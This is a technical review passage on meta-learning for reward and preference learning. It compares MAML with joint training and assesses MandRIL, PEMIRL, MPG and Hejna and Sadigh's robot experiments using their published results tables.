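Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, give the general rule for linear regression. Joint training and MAML each learn a starting point that is a weighted average of the tasks' optima. Joint training weights each task by its curvature h, which measures how steeply the loss rises away from the optimum. With plenty of adaptation data, MAML weights each task by h(1 − αh)² instead, where α is the step size. The curvatures here are 1 and 4, so the weights are 1 and 4 for joint training and 0.64 and 0.16 for MAML.

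Collins and colleagues also find that MAML gains most over joint training when the slow tasks have similar optima that lie far from those of the fast tasks. In their approximation, the error after adaptation from the joint starting point is 1 + R²/r times the error from MAML's, where R is the distance between the centres of the two groups and r is the variance of the slow tasks' optima. In reward learning, the slow tasks would be users whose preferences gradient descent learns slowly, and MAML would help most if these users wanted similar things to each other but different things from everyone else. It would help less if the slow users all wanted different things, because no starting point would be close to most of them.

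The approximation assumes many more adaptation examples than parameters, which is unrealistic for a new user who gives five demonstrations to a neural network. However, Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks to recognise handwritten characters from one example each. The hard tasks were to tell apart characters from the same alphabet. MAML got 81% right on new hard tasks when the hard tasks came from several alphabets, and 95% when the training and test tasks each used only one alphabet for the hard cases. Joint training got about 45% in both cases.

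### The starting point as a prior

A few gradient steps cannot take the weights very far, so the adapted reward stays close to the starting point. This resembles Gleave and Habryka's penalty, which holds each task's weights close to a mean. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that for a quadratic loss the correspondence is exact. After k steps from θ, gradient descent arrives at the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. With a single weight, the strength of that prior (one divided by its variance) is

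λ = h(1 − αh)^k / (1 − (1 − αh)^k).

For the slow task in the example, one step corresponds to λ = 4, five steps to about 0.5 and twenty steps to about 0.01. The number of steps therefore controls how much the other tasks influence the learned reward, as λ did in the gridworld method. This influence is strong after a few steps and shrinks to almost nothing as the number of steps grows.

Unlike an ordinary prior, this one depends on the new task's data through the curvature. It constrains weights less when they strongly affect the likelihood of the demonstrations. For the fast task, one step corresponds to λ = 1 instead of 4.

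Adding demonstrations does not by itself weaken the prior, because Xu and colleagues average over demonstrations, as Gleave and Habryka do in their published gradient. To weaken it, the user has to take more inner gradient steps. Xu and colleagues trained with only a few, often just one, but found that performance on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps.

The IRL loss is not quadratic, because its curvature varies. In the two-route example, the curvature comes from the variance of the visits, which is 0.25 when both routes are equally likely and 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian reading a coarse approximation for deep networks, and think the adapted weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any such prior. The reading still explains why a good starting point reduces overfitting, but MandRIL does not estimate uncertainty. It returns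 a single reward, with no indication of which parts came from the new demonstrations and which from the other tasks.

### SpriteWorld: rearranged objects and unseen sprites

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks seen from above, with pictures (sprites) from the computer game StarCraft. Each task places three sprites on random terrain, one as the goal and two as obstacles. In every task, the penalty is 8 for crossing an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. A starting point can therefore store the terrain penalties, but the demonstrations of a new task have to show which sprite is the goal. There are 161,700 ways to choose three sprites from 100, and the training set had 1,000 tasks. A planner that knew the true penalties produced the demonstrations.

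For each new task, the researchers gave the demonstrations in one layout, then rearranged the same objects and measured how much value an agent lost by planning with the learned reward. The rearrangement matters because a network can fit one layout by memorising the demonstrated path. Two other meta-learning methods, a recurrent network and a network that received the demonstrations as an extra input, did roughly that, performing well in the original layout and badly in the new one.

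With only a few demonstrations, MandRIL lost much less value than any alternative. The strongest alternative, a network trained from scratch on the new task, caught up at about 20 demonstrations, as expected if MandRIL's learned starting weights act as a prior. Pretraining on a single task was no better than starting from random weights, and pretraining on all the tasks was worse (negative transfer).

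MandRIL also did best when the new tasks used sprites that had not appeared in training, so it had evidently learned more than a fixed value for each picture. But the test used only five new sprites, all from the same game, and the costs followed the same rules as before. The result is evidence that the method can handle a new object in a familiar role. It doesn't show what would happen if a user cared about something that never affected the reward in training, such as the distance from one particular obstacle.

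### SUNCG: five demonstrations in a simulated house

The second test had 1,413 tasks set in simulated homes from the SUNCG dataset. In the 697 NAV tasks, the agent had to go to an object or a place. In the 716 PICK tasks, it had to fetch an object and take it somewhere else, such as moving a cup to the bedroom. The reward network received panoramic views from the agent's position with each pixel given one of 61 object labels, so it did not have to learn to recognize objects.

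Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks. They tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in houses not in the training set, with five demonstrations per task. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | PICK, training houses | NAV, training houses | PICK, unseen houses | NAV, unseen houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
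| Training from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Average-gradient pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

(The paper also prints totals over both kinds of task, but MandRIL's do not match the mix of tasks that the other rows imply. At that mix, its total in the training houses would be about 72%, not the printed 77.3%.)

MandRIL's advantage was mostly on PICK, where it beat training from scratch by 10 points in the training houses and 8 in the unseen ones. On NAV it led by 3 points in the training houses and 1 in the unseen ones. Judging from the totals, the unseen houses had only about 55 PICK tasks, so the 8-point gap there is four or five tasks per run. MandRIL did better in all four comparisons, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

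Training from scratch did better than one might expect with only five demonstrations. The planner evaluates every place the demonstrator could have gone, so even a network that learns a single task processes every view in the house, about 2,258 on average. These views give it plenty of variety for learning visual features. Shared structure would probably help more if the new task came with fewer images.

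Before adaptation, MandRIL's reward was almost useless for PICK. As in the two-task example, a starting point can adapt well even if it is a bad reward beforehand. Someone who deploys such a system therefore can't skip the demonstrations and expect sensible default behaviour. A pretrained average might be a safer default, even if it adapts less well.

### Does pretraining do as well?

Average-gradient pretraining did worse than starting from scratch in every column, probably because the tasks conflict. In the same house, the agent should go to the cup in one task and to the vase in another, so fine-tuning must undo a compromise between them before it can learn the new target.

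The baseline is also a weak form of pretraining, because it trained one network with one output. Xu and colleagues did not test the usual multi-task design, which has a separate output for each task. Their result shows that an average reward is a bad starting point, but not whether separate outputs would have matched MandRIL.

Mandi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, finding that pretraining equalled or beat meta-reinforcement learning on new games and manipulation tasks. Their setting differs from MandRIL's in several ways that favour pretraining. For example, their policy can identify the task from a single observation, so it can learn every task without trading one off against another. In MandRIL's SUNCG experiments, however, the same view of a kitchen can have different rewards depending on the task.

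The amount of adaptation data differs too. In the platform game Coinrun, Mandi and colleagues let each agent practise for 2 million steps on every new level with the true reward available, whereas MandRIL had five demonstrations and no reward. A starting point matters less when the agent has so much data to correct it. On Atari games, agents trained from scratch were competitive with all the pretrained agents after 100,000 steps.

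They also used Reptile, not MAML, to learn a starting point. With the three inner steps they used in Coinrun, Reptile would start at 0.67 in the two-task example, much closer to joint training's 0.8 than to MAML's 0.2, so a small difference from joint training is not surprising. Their advice to include multi-task pretraining as a baseline still holds.

Research on other kinds of learning doesn't clearly favour either method. Miranda and colleagues found a small average difference across image benchmarks, but large differences in both directions on individual datasets. Pretraining was ahead by 1.2 standard deviations on a dataset of flowers, while MAML was ahead by 1.0 on one of aircraft. Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, proved for linear models that ordinary joint training finds a suboptimal starting point for fine-tuning that changes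 the weights in only a few directions, and that a meta-learning method finds the best one. Meta-learning also did better when they trained a language model to continue conversations between different personas, a task closer to learning from different users than video games are.

*Meta-World+* (2025), a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, provides more recent evidence that new jobs are hard for meta-learning. When the test jobs differ from the training jobs, MAML and a method based on a recurrent network have only modest success, with no statistical difference between the two. Meta-learning does better on variations of a single job. This agrees with Mandi and colleagues' explanation of meta-learning's earlier successes, although the results do not include a pretrained agent for comparison.

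The cleanest recent comparison of meta-learning and joint training on preference data is *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026). Treating each language as a task, they trained language models with MAML on preference comparisons in several languages, then adapted them to a new one. Their baseline used the same data and training procedure but set the inner step size to zero, which turns MAML into joint training. Most experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss without a separate reward model. They measured how often a fixed reward model rated the adapted model's replies above the original model's.

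MAML had the clearest advantage with the least data. With 100 comparisons in the target language, a small model with 270 million parameters did significantly better from the MAML starting point than from the joint one when the target was unrelated to the Romance languages used in training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, MAML was still ahead with 8,000 comparisons, by between 1 and 8 points in the three languages tested. In French, joint training was even worse than using the French data alone, at 56.9% against 64.9%. With 40,000 comparisons, joint training led by 2 to 3 points in all three languages on the larger model, but MAML still led by 4 to 10 points on the small one.

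These results complicate the explanation that pretraining works whenever the input identifies the task. A French prompt identifies the task as French, yet MAML still helped when data were scarce. In Lin and colleagues' theory, which covers only linear models, MAML's advantage depends on how the tasks' optima are arranged. MAML adapts faster if it shifts the joint starting point toward the plain average of the optima, as it does in the two-task example, and if the inner step is small enough. The evidence is also weaker for rewards themselves. When Lin and colleagues applied MAML to separate reward models and adapted them with thousands of comparisons, it beat training on the target language alone but was only competitive with joint training. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies MAML to the rewards of individual users, whose prompts may reveal nothing about what they prefer.

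Recent comparisons of methods that learn from demonstrations do not include MandRIL, which can't handle the continuous states that robots now work with. Liu and Zhang compared ten methods on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, each with few demonstrations of the target task and many of related ones. On average, AIRL trained jointly on all the demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time and PEMIRL 11%. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's result to how much of the fixed training budget meta-training uses. That budget suits a user who wants one new task learned, whereas the benefits of meta-training are meant to add up over many tasks.

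Their own method reached 81% without a MAML-style inner step. It trains one network on all the tasks together, but the network also takes a demonstration as input and learns to judge whether a given action fits the demonstrated task. With this input, the network no longer has to average contradictory goals. A second component rewards the agent for returning to states like those in the demonstrations, and the agent can practise in the target environment. Both components contributed to the result, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning on a demonstration. In SpriteWorld, where a similar input led to overfitting, the network learned only from demonstrations, with no practice to correct it.

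## Demonstrations without task labels: PEMIRL and a 2026 successor

MandRIL requires someone to record which demonstrations belong to the same task. A household robot could collect hundreds of recordings of people carrying mugs with no record of who each person was or what they cared about that day. PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), introduced in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), can learn from these unlabelled demonstrations. It also handles continuous movements and unknown dynamics, which MandRIL can't, but it needs a simulator for training.

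The clustering methods also accept unlabelled demonstrations, but they fit a separate reward to each cluster. PEMIRL fits one reward function to all the demonstrations and gives it an extra input, the latent context variable m. This is a short vector, inferred from a demonstration, that identifies the task. In the coffee household, m might encode how far from the laptop a person wants the mug. Two people who prefer different distances get different values of m, but their demonstrations train the same network, so it can learn their shared dislike of spills from all the data.

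### From one demonstration to a reward

PEMIRL extends AIRL, the adversarial method that Gleave and Habryka used in Meta-AIRL, by giving m to every part:

- The inference network q(m | τ) reads a demonstration τ and outputs a probability distribution over m.
- The reward network f(s, a, m) scores action a in state s for the task that m describes.
- The policy network π(a | s, m) acts in the simulator and so produces behaviour to compare with the demonstrations.
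- The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstrator. It needs no network of its own, because AIRL's formula computes this from f(s, a, m) and π(a | s, m).

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of demonstrations and infer a value of m from each.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with these values, keeping m fixed for the whole episode.
3. Train the inference network to recover m from the policy's trajectories.
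4. Adjust the reward so that the discriminator better separates the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and so that m becomes easier to recover.
5. Train the policy to get higher scores from the discriminator.

The algorithm doesn't require a known task distribution. Because it can't sample tasks directly, it samples demonstrations and uses the values of m inferred from them.

When an unseen user gives one demonstration, the inference network turns it into a value of m, which determines that user's reward without any gradient steps. The robot can then run the existing policy with the new m, or train a new policy on the new reward. However, PEMIRL can only represent rewards that the network can express by changing m, and more demonstrations cannot move a reward outside that learned family. MandRIL can take more gradient steps away from its starting point when a user provides plenty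 of data. The experiments used a single demonstration for each new task, so they don't show how much additional demonstrations would help.

### Why the reward might ignore the context variable

Adversarial IRL does not force the reward to depend on m. If the inference network gave every demonstration the same value of m, the reward would be a single compromise across all the demonstrations, as in joint training, and the policy would learn to imitate them as a whole. The discriminator could not detect this, because m would look the same for the demonstrations and for the policy. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL to large interacting populations, such as taxi drivers with different trip preferences, and describes the same risk. Each part of the algorithm receives m as a fixed input,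 so the learned reward can end up independent of m and therefore identical for all tasks.

PEMIRL prevents this by rewarding a link between m and behaviour. The measure of the link is the mutual information

I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)],

where m comes from the task distribution and τ from the trajectories that the reward makes likely for that m. It is zero if the trajectories reveal nothing about m. The exact p(m | τ) is too expensive to compute, so PEMIRL puts the inference network in its place. The term log p(m) does not depend on any of the networks and drops out, which leaves

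L_info = E[log q(m | τ)].

In words, the algorithm picks a value of m, generates behaviour with the corresponding reward, and checks how well the inference network can recover m from that behaviour. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user, one who wants the mug near the laptop and one who wants it far away. If the reward ignores m, both values produce the same behaviour, the best possible guess is 50%, and L_info is log 0.5, or −0.69. If the reward sends the mug to different sides of the table and the network gives the right value 95% of the time, L_info rises to about −0.05. (Here "gives the right value 95% of the time" means that it assigns the right value a probability of 95%.)

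The gradient of this term raises the reward of trajectories from which m is easier than average to recover and lowers the reward of the others. This can exaggerate differences between tasks. If one person keeps the mug 28 centimetres from the laptop and another keeps it at 32, the term might favour distances of 20 and 40 because they are easier to tell apart. The ordinary IRL objective, which matches the demonstrations for each m, pulls the reward back toward the true distances. The researchers gave L_info a weight of 0.1 in all their experiments.

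The term also requires only that m be recoverable from behaviour, so m may not capture what a person wants. If some people carry the mug in their left hand and others in their right, m could encode which hand they use instead. Without labels, the algorithm cannot identify two different-looking recordings as coming from one person with one set of preferences.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* doubted that the term was necessary. The reviewer argued that training would already push the discriminator to use m, because this makes the policy's job harder, and that the policy would then have to use m as well. The published version reports a test in a maze where the researchers moved a barrier after the demonstration. PEMIRL scored −14.13 with the term and −39.24 without it, while imitation methods scored about −29 (scores closer to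 zero are better). This shows that the published algorithm needs the term. However, L_info is also what trains the inference network in that algorithm, so the test does not settle whether the reviewer's alternative, training that network through the discriminator, would work.

The length of m mattered less. PEMIRL scored −10.58 when m had one dimension, −14.13 with three and −15.41 with five. The researchers put the true number of dimensions in this maze at three.

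### What PEMIRL assumes about the tasks

All tasks share the same states, actions, starting-state distribution and dynamics, and only the reward depends on m. The demonstrations and the new task are drawn independently from the same task distribution.

The demonstrators also have to behave as the maximum entropy model predicts, and a key lemma holds only when actions have deterministic outcomes. Under that lemma, a fully trained policy produces the same distribution of trajectories as the maximum entropy formula, so PEMIRL can use the policy's trajectories to estimate its gradients. When outcomes are random, the two distributions can differ. Suppose that crossing a wet floor is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 2 or one worth −2. A policy trained in the simulator values the crossing at the average, 0. The formula values it at the logarithm of the average exponential, about 1.3, because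 it treats the outcome as partly under the agent's control.

The researchers tested how much this matters by adding random noise to the movements in the maze with the moved barrier. PEMIRL scored −17.39, well above the best imitation method's −30.58. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in a 60 by 100 centimetre maze, so the result is evidence about small disturbances, not about falls or spills.

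### Imitating a new task from one demonstration

The first experiments tested the policy that PEMIRL learns along with the reward, in four simulated environments. A point had to get around a barrier to a goal, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forward or backward, a robot arm had to sweep an object to a goal, and a Sawyer arm had to push a mug to a goal. Every environment except the ant's had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with different goals. Each method received one demonstration of the test task.

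The researchers compared PEMIRL with two imitation methods that also infer m. Meta-IL trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator, but neither is designed to recover a reward. The researchers also trained plain AIRL on all the demonstrations without m. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Mug pusher |
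|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL without m | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Random actions | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

PEMIRL performed about as well as Meta-InfoGAIL except on the sweeper, where it did somewhat better. AIRL did much worse because it learned an average of incompatible goals. So m clearly helps, but a robot that only has to imitate gains little from also learning a reward.

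The experiments also required only modest generalisation. A reviewer noted that the ant had only two tasks, forward and backward, so it did not need to generalise to new ones. The reviewer added that the test goals in the other environments were presumably close to some of the training goals. The experiments therefore test whether the inference network can interpolate between tasks it has seen, which is easier than recognising a new kind of preference.

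### A moved barrier and a disabled ant

A reward should be most useful when the demonstrated movements no longer work. To test this, the researchers gave the demonstration in the usual environment, then changed the dynamics but kept the goal. In the maze, they moved the barrier to the other side, so the point had to take a different route. They also shortened and disabled the ant's two front legs, so it had to find a new gait.

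The policies from the first experiments could only be run as they were. The researchers used the learned rewards to train a new policy by trial and error in the changed environment.

| What transfers | Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Meta-IL | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Policy | Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| Policy | PEMIRL | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Reward | AIRL without m | −29.07 | −76.21 |
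| Reward | Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| Reward | PEMIRL | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| – | Expert in the changed environment | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The most informative comparison is between PEMIRL's own policy and its own reward, which come from the same training run and the same inferred m. Retraining on the reward closed 84% of the gap between the old policy and the expert in the maze, and 53% of it for the ant. The old policy had stored a route and a gait, which the change made useless, while the reward had stored enough about the goal for the agent to find new ones. (The −9.04 is better than the −14.13 from the test without L_info's removal, presumably because the researchers ran the two experiments separately.)

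Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator did not work as a reward. As its policy improves, the discriminator loses the ability to tell the policy from the demonstrator, and its output ends up nearly the same everywhere. PEMIRL avoids this by using f as the reward, as AIRL does, and not the discriminator's output. Following Fu and colleagues, the researchers also built f from two networks, r and h:

f = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m),

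where s′ is the next state and γ discounts the future. Along a trajectory, h is added on entering each state and subtracted on leaving it, so it can guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. This lets r describe the goal and h absorb much of what depends on the dynamics.

When Gleave and Habryka retrained policies on AIRL rewards, most attempts failed because of overfitting. To limit such overfitting, PEMIRL trains its discriminator against behaviour from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. PEMIRL's tasks were also simpler to describe, since their true rewards mostly measured distance to a goal or speed in one direction.

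One demonstration is enough to specify the goal, but the robot still needs millions of simulation steps to learn how to reach it. Retraining took 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million when the researchers used the true reward.

The imitation policies had no such practice and had never seen the dynamics change, so their failure is unsurprising. Another reviewer suggested that they might have done better if the training tasks had included barriers in different places. The experiment shows that a learned reward can remain useful after a change that makes a policy fail, but it doesn't compare reward learning with imitation methods trained for such changes.

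Tran and colleagues provide more recent evidence from a simulated recommender system where users tire of topics. They removed more and more of each user's favourite genre from the recommendations, which pushed users into situations that their own data rarely covered. Copying each user's old behaviour worked well when nothing was removed but got worse as more was removed. Rewards fitted to each user separately also got worse, losing about 17 percentage points of return for every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in situations missing from that user's data. Rewards learned from all users together showed no clear loss. So a reward transfers better than a policy only if it is right in the states that the new behaviour reaches. Unlike PEMIRL, this method needs to know which user produced each piece of data, but it learns the rewards from recorded behaviour, without a simulator.

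PEMIRL's demonstrators were all artificial agents trained on the true reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and they were consistent and close to optimal. But a person may carry the mug near the laptop once because somebody is standing in the way, and with a single demonstration the inference network cannot distinguish such an accident from a preference.

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues used human demonstrations in one of the four environments in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their method, MH-AIRL, adds a second latent variable that can change at every step and represents the skill in use, such as opening a cabinet. It therefore learns each skill from all the tasks that need it. In a simulated kitchen, where each task is a sequence of four jobs, it scored 353 out of 400, compared with 84 without the task variable. It did better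 than PEMIRL in all four environments, especially the harder ones. However, the researchers supplied the task variable at test time and scored the policy, not the reward, so the result does not show that the method can infer what a person wants from a human demonstration.

### MPG: sorted demonstrations and practice on one task

Before PEMIRL can be used for a new user, its agent has to practise on the training tasks, which took 32 million simulation steps for the point maze. Liu and Zhang designed their 2026 method, Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL (MPG), for cases where there are recordings of many related tasks but only a few demonstrations of the new one, and the agent can practise only on the new task. MPG needs to know which demonstrations come from the same task, so it can't learn from an unsorted set as PEMIRL can.

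MPG's discriminator, d(τ, s, a), estimates whether action a in state s fits the task in demonstration τ. One encoder compresses the demonstration into a vector, which plays the role of m, and another processes the state and action. The discriminator trains on three sets of pairs:

- a demonstration and an expert action from the same task, labelled as a match;
- a demonstration and an expert action from a different task, labelled as a mismatch;
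- a demonstration and an action from the agent's own practice, also labelled as a mismatch.

The pairs from different tasks serve the same purpose as PEMIRL's mutual-information term, L_info, because a network that ignored the demonstration could not distinguish an expert action for the right task from one for the wrong task. This is more direct than L_info, but it works only because the demonstrations are sorted by task. It also treats tasks as more different than they may be. In the block-stacking experiment, the target task was to put the purple block on the blue one, and a related task was to put it on the green one. Both begin by picking up the purple block, so the same movement appears as a match in some pairs and a mismatch in others.

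(The loss printed in the paper can't be used as it stands. Minimising it pushes the outputs toward 0 or 1 without limit, and maximising it reverses the labels. The text describes an ordinary classification loss, which is presumably what the experiments used.)

### Guiding the agent back after a mistake

A discriminator is little help to an agent in states far from expert behavior, because every action there may get an equally low score. MPG therefore learns a proximity function p(s), which estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Despite the name, a high value means the state is far away.

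To learn p, the algorithm makes its values as high as possible on the states the agent visits, subject to two constraints:

p(s_t) ≤ p(s_{t+1}) + ζ for every step the agent took, and p(s) = 0 for every expert state.

Here ζ is the cost of one step, which Liu and Zhang set to 0.001. Suppose the agent has once got from a certain state to an expert state in seven steps, and another time in three. The longer route limits the value to 0.007 and the shorter one to 0.003, so maximising p gives 0.003, the length of the shortest known route. If the agent has never found a way back, nothing holds the value down and it rises toward its maximum of 1. (In practice the constraints are penalties, so the network satisfies them only approximately.)

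The full reward adds the two parts:

R = d(s_t, a_t) + λ[p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1})], with λ = 100.

A step toward the expert states then adds 0.1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 0.1, while the discriminator adds between 0 and 1. Dropping a block at the wrong moment can reduce the reward much more, because it can take the agent from a state near the demonstrations to one with no known way back. Liu and Zhang think this is why the proximity reward helps with block stacking, where such mistakes are hard to undo.

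A few target demonstrations provide few expert states for the agent to return to. MPG adds more by treating any state in the agent's own experience as an expert state if the discriminator's confidence in the action taken there passes a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. Through this step, data from related tasks influence the proximity function, which otherwise trains only on the target task. However, a high-confidence error by the discriminator can guide the agent back to the wrong state.

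### Results on nine tasks

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, block stacking and seven manipulation tasks with varying positions of the arm, the table and the objects. The related data included 200 demonstrations of each related task. There were three such tasks for the maze, three for block stacking and ten for manipulation, such as closing a drawer or hammering. Planners and hand-written programs produced all the demonstrations.

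For each task, the table compares MPG's success rate with those of PEMIRL and the best of the nine baselines. GAIL trains a policy against a discriminator. The two behaviour cloning (BC) methods copy demonstrated actions after pretraining on the related tasks. Goal Proximity learns from the target demonstrations how close a state is to the goal.

| Task | Target demonstrations | MPG (%) | Best baseline (%) | PEMIRL (%) |
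|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1 | 96.0 (Goal Proximity) | 15.4 |
| Block stacking | 25 | 61.6 | 25.9 (GAIL) | 0.7 |
| Drawer open | 5 | 94.1 | 66.4 (Transformer-BC) | 34.2 |
| Door lock | 10 | 57.6 | 52.0 (DemoConditioned-BC) | 15.4 |
| Door unlock | 5 | 78.6 | 61.4 (DemoConditioned-BC) | 7.1 |
| Plate slide back | 5 | 63.9 | 35.5 (GAIL) | 13.3 |
| Door open | 2 | 97.0 | 50.2 (GAIL) | 4.5 |
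| Lever pull | 25 | 93.2 | 52.2 (GAIL) | 5.9 |
| Button press behind a wall | 10 | 90.5 | 69.0 (DemoConditioned-BC) | 2.5 |

MPG had the highest average on every task but the maze, where it was 2 points behind. Some of the leads are uncertain because each method had only five training runs. On the door lock, MPG's 95% confidence interval extends 32 points in each direction, so its lead of under 6 points is weak evidence that it is better. On opening a door, MPG reached 97% with two demonstrations, with an interval of about 1 point.

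DemoConditioned-BC, which learns no reward, had the highest average of the baselines, at 41%. Of the methods that learn a reward, only MPG did better. Liu and Zhang conclude that with few demonstrations and much variation, inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly.

PEMIRL's results are so low that they probably reflect the set-up more than the idea of a context variable. The training budget was fixed, and Liu and Zhang's published training curves for MPG run to between 6 and 12 million steps. If PEMIRL had a similar budget, it trained for far fewer steps than the 32 million it took to converge on its original maze. It also had far fewer tasks to learn from than the 100 in most of the original experiments. The manipulation tasks differ in their dynamics, which breaks one of PEMIRL's assumptions. Every other method that learned by practice started from a policy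 that already copied the demonstrations, which PEMIRL's design did not allow.

### What the related demonstrations contributed

When Liu and Zhang removed the related tasks' data, MPG's performance fell in most environments to about the level of the proximity function alone. The discriminator therefore helps mainly because of what it learns from other tasks.

Adding related tasks helped only up to a point. In block stacking, increasing the number of tasks from two to four improved the result, but increasing it from four to eight did not. In lever pulling, the number of tasks made almost no difference. Adding target demonstrations helped more reliably. On the door lock, for example, success kept rising from 5 demonstrations to 25. With 200 target demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks and the simpler methods about 70%, and Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage.

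Adding the proximity reward to GAIL, which doesn't use related tasks, improved it on three of five tasks. But on the manipulation tasks, this combination needed 200 target demonstrations to work consistently. An algorithm can guide an agent back to expert states only if it has enough of those states, and in MPG the multi-task discriminator supplies the missing ones.

Even with more demonstrations, MPG stopped improving at about 60% on block stacking and on sliding a plate back. Liu and Zhang suspect that further progress needs a better reward or a better reinforcement learning algorithm. They also note that the related demonstrations must come from the same kind of robot in the same domain, and that the agent needs a lot of practice even though it needs few demonstrations.

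The most important limitation for reward learning is that MPG's reward cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch. It trains alongside one policy and keeps changing in response to that policy's mistakes. Freezing the reward can also fail. The baseline DVD trains a similar discriminator on the demonstrations beforehand and keeps it fixed, but it succeeded only 15% of the time because the policy learned to score well without doing the task. PEMIRL's reward still worked when used to retrain a policy in a changed maze, but Liu and Zhang did not test MPG this way. If somebody moved the table or replaced the arm, MPG would have to practise again with the demonstrations and update its reward as it went.

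## Adapting to a new task from a few comparisons: Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments

People can answer preference queries about a task they couldn't demonstrate, but PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which learns every task from scratch, needs far too many answers. It fits a reward network to people's comparisons of short segments of the robot's behaviour and trains the robot on that reward. Hejna and Sadigh kept this loop but started the reward network from weights that MAML had learned on comparisons from earlier tasks.

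### Comparisons from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh's main experiments use Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation tasks. The pretraining data came from ten tasks, each in 25 variations with the objects and goals in different places, which makes 250 reward functions. For each reward function, scripted policies produced 52 episodes. The arm performed the correct variation of the task in 15 episodes, a different variation in 25 and a different task in 10, and it moved at random in 2. Hejna and Sadigh then drew 6,000 random pairs of 25-step segments for each reward function, and a program labelled the segment with the higher true reward as the better one.

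If the earlier rewards are unknown, Hejna and Sadigh suggest treating behaviour from a task's own policy as better than behaviour from other tasks' policies. They did not need this in their experiments because every earlier reward was available.

The reward network's input does not include the goal position, so two variations of the same job can look alike, and only the comparisons show where the object should end up. A single pretrained reward has to average these contradictory tasks, so MAML should have an advantage here. However, the experiments have no baseline that pretrains on all the tasks jointly, with or without a separate output for each. They can show that pretraining on other tasks helps, but not that MAML is the best way to do it.

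Pretraining minimises the Bradley–Terry loss L after an inner step. With ψ for the starting weights and D_i for the comparisons from task i, the printed objective is

min over ψ of Σ_i L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i).

The same D_i appears in both the inner and outer loops, whereas standard MAML computes the outer loss on held-out data. The hyperparameters list 32 comparisons for the inner step and another 32 for the outer loss, so the code presumably uses separate data for each, as standard MAML does.

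### Resetting before each refit

On a new task, the method repeats five steps:

1. The robot practises for a while, usually 5,000 time steps.
2. The system selects pairs of segments from this experience and asks the user which is better. It trains three reward networks and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most. (The first batch is random.)
3. It resets the reward networks to their pretrained weights.
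4. It refits them on all the answers collected so far.
5. It scores the robot's stored experience with the new reward and continues to train the policy, using a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic.

The third step discards what the networks have learned about the new task, but the answers are kept, and the networks learn from them again in step 4. The reset is useful because MAML pretraining optimizes the weights so that a few gradient steps from that exact point work well. It does not optimize the weights reached after the first batch of answers to be a good starting point.

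Early answers can also mislead. At first the arm mostly waves about, so the user compares segments in which it never touches the drawer. A reward fitted to eight such answers may be badly wrong about drawers, and further fine-tuning would have to correct those errors. Hejna and Sadigh point out that the best-fitting reward keeps changing as new answers arrive, and that refitting from the start lets MAML use all the answers at once.

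Resetting also preserves the prior, because the influence of the earlier tasks fades as the reward takes more gradient steps from its starting point, as with MandRIL. With 200 answers in batches of eight, the system refits the reward 25 times. Each refit takes at most 40 MAML steps, followed by ordinary training if the reward still gets fewer than 95% of the answers right. Without resets, the MAML steps could add up to 1,000, which could leave little of the prior.

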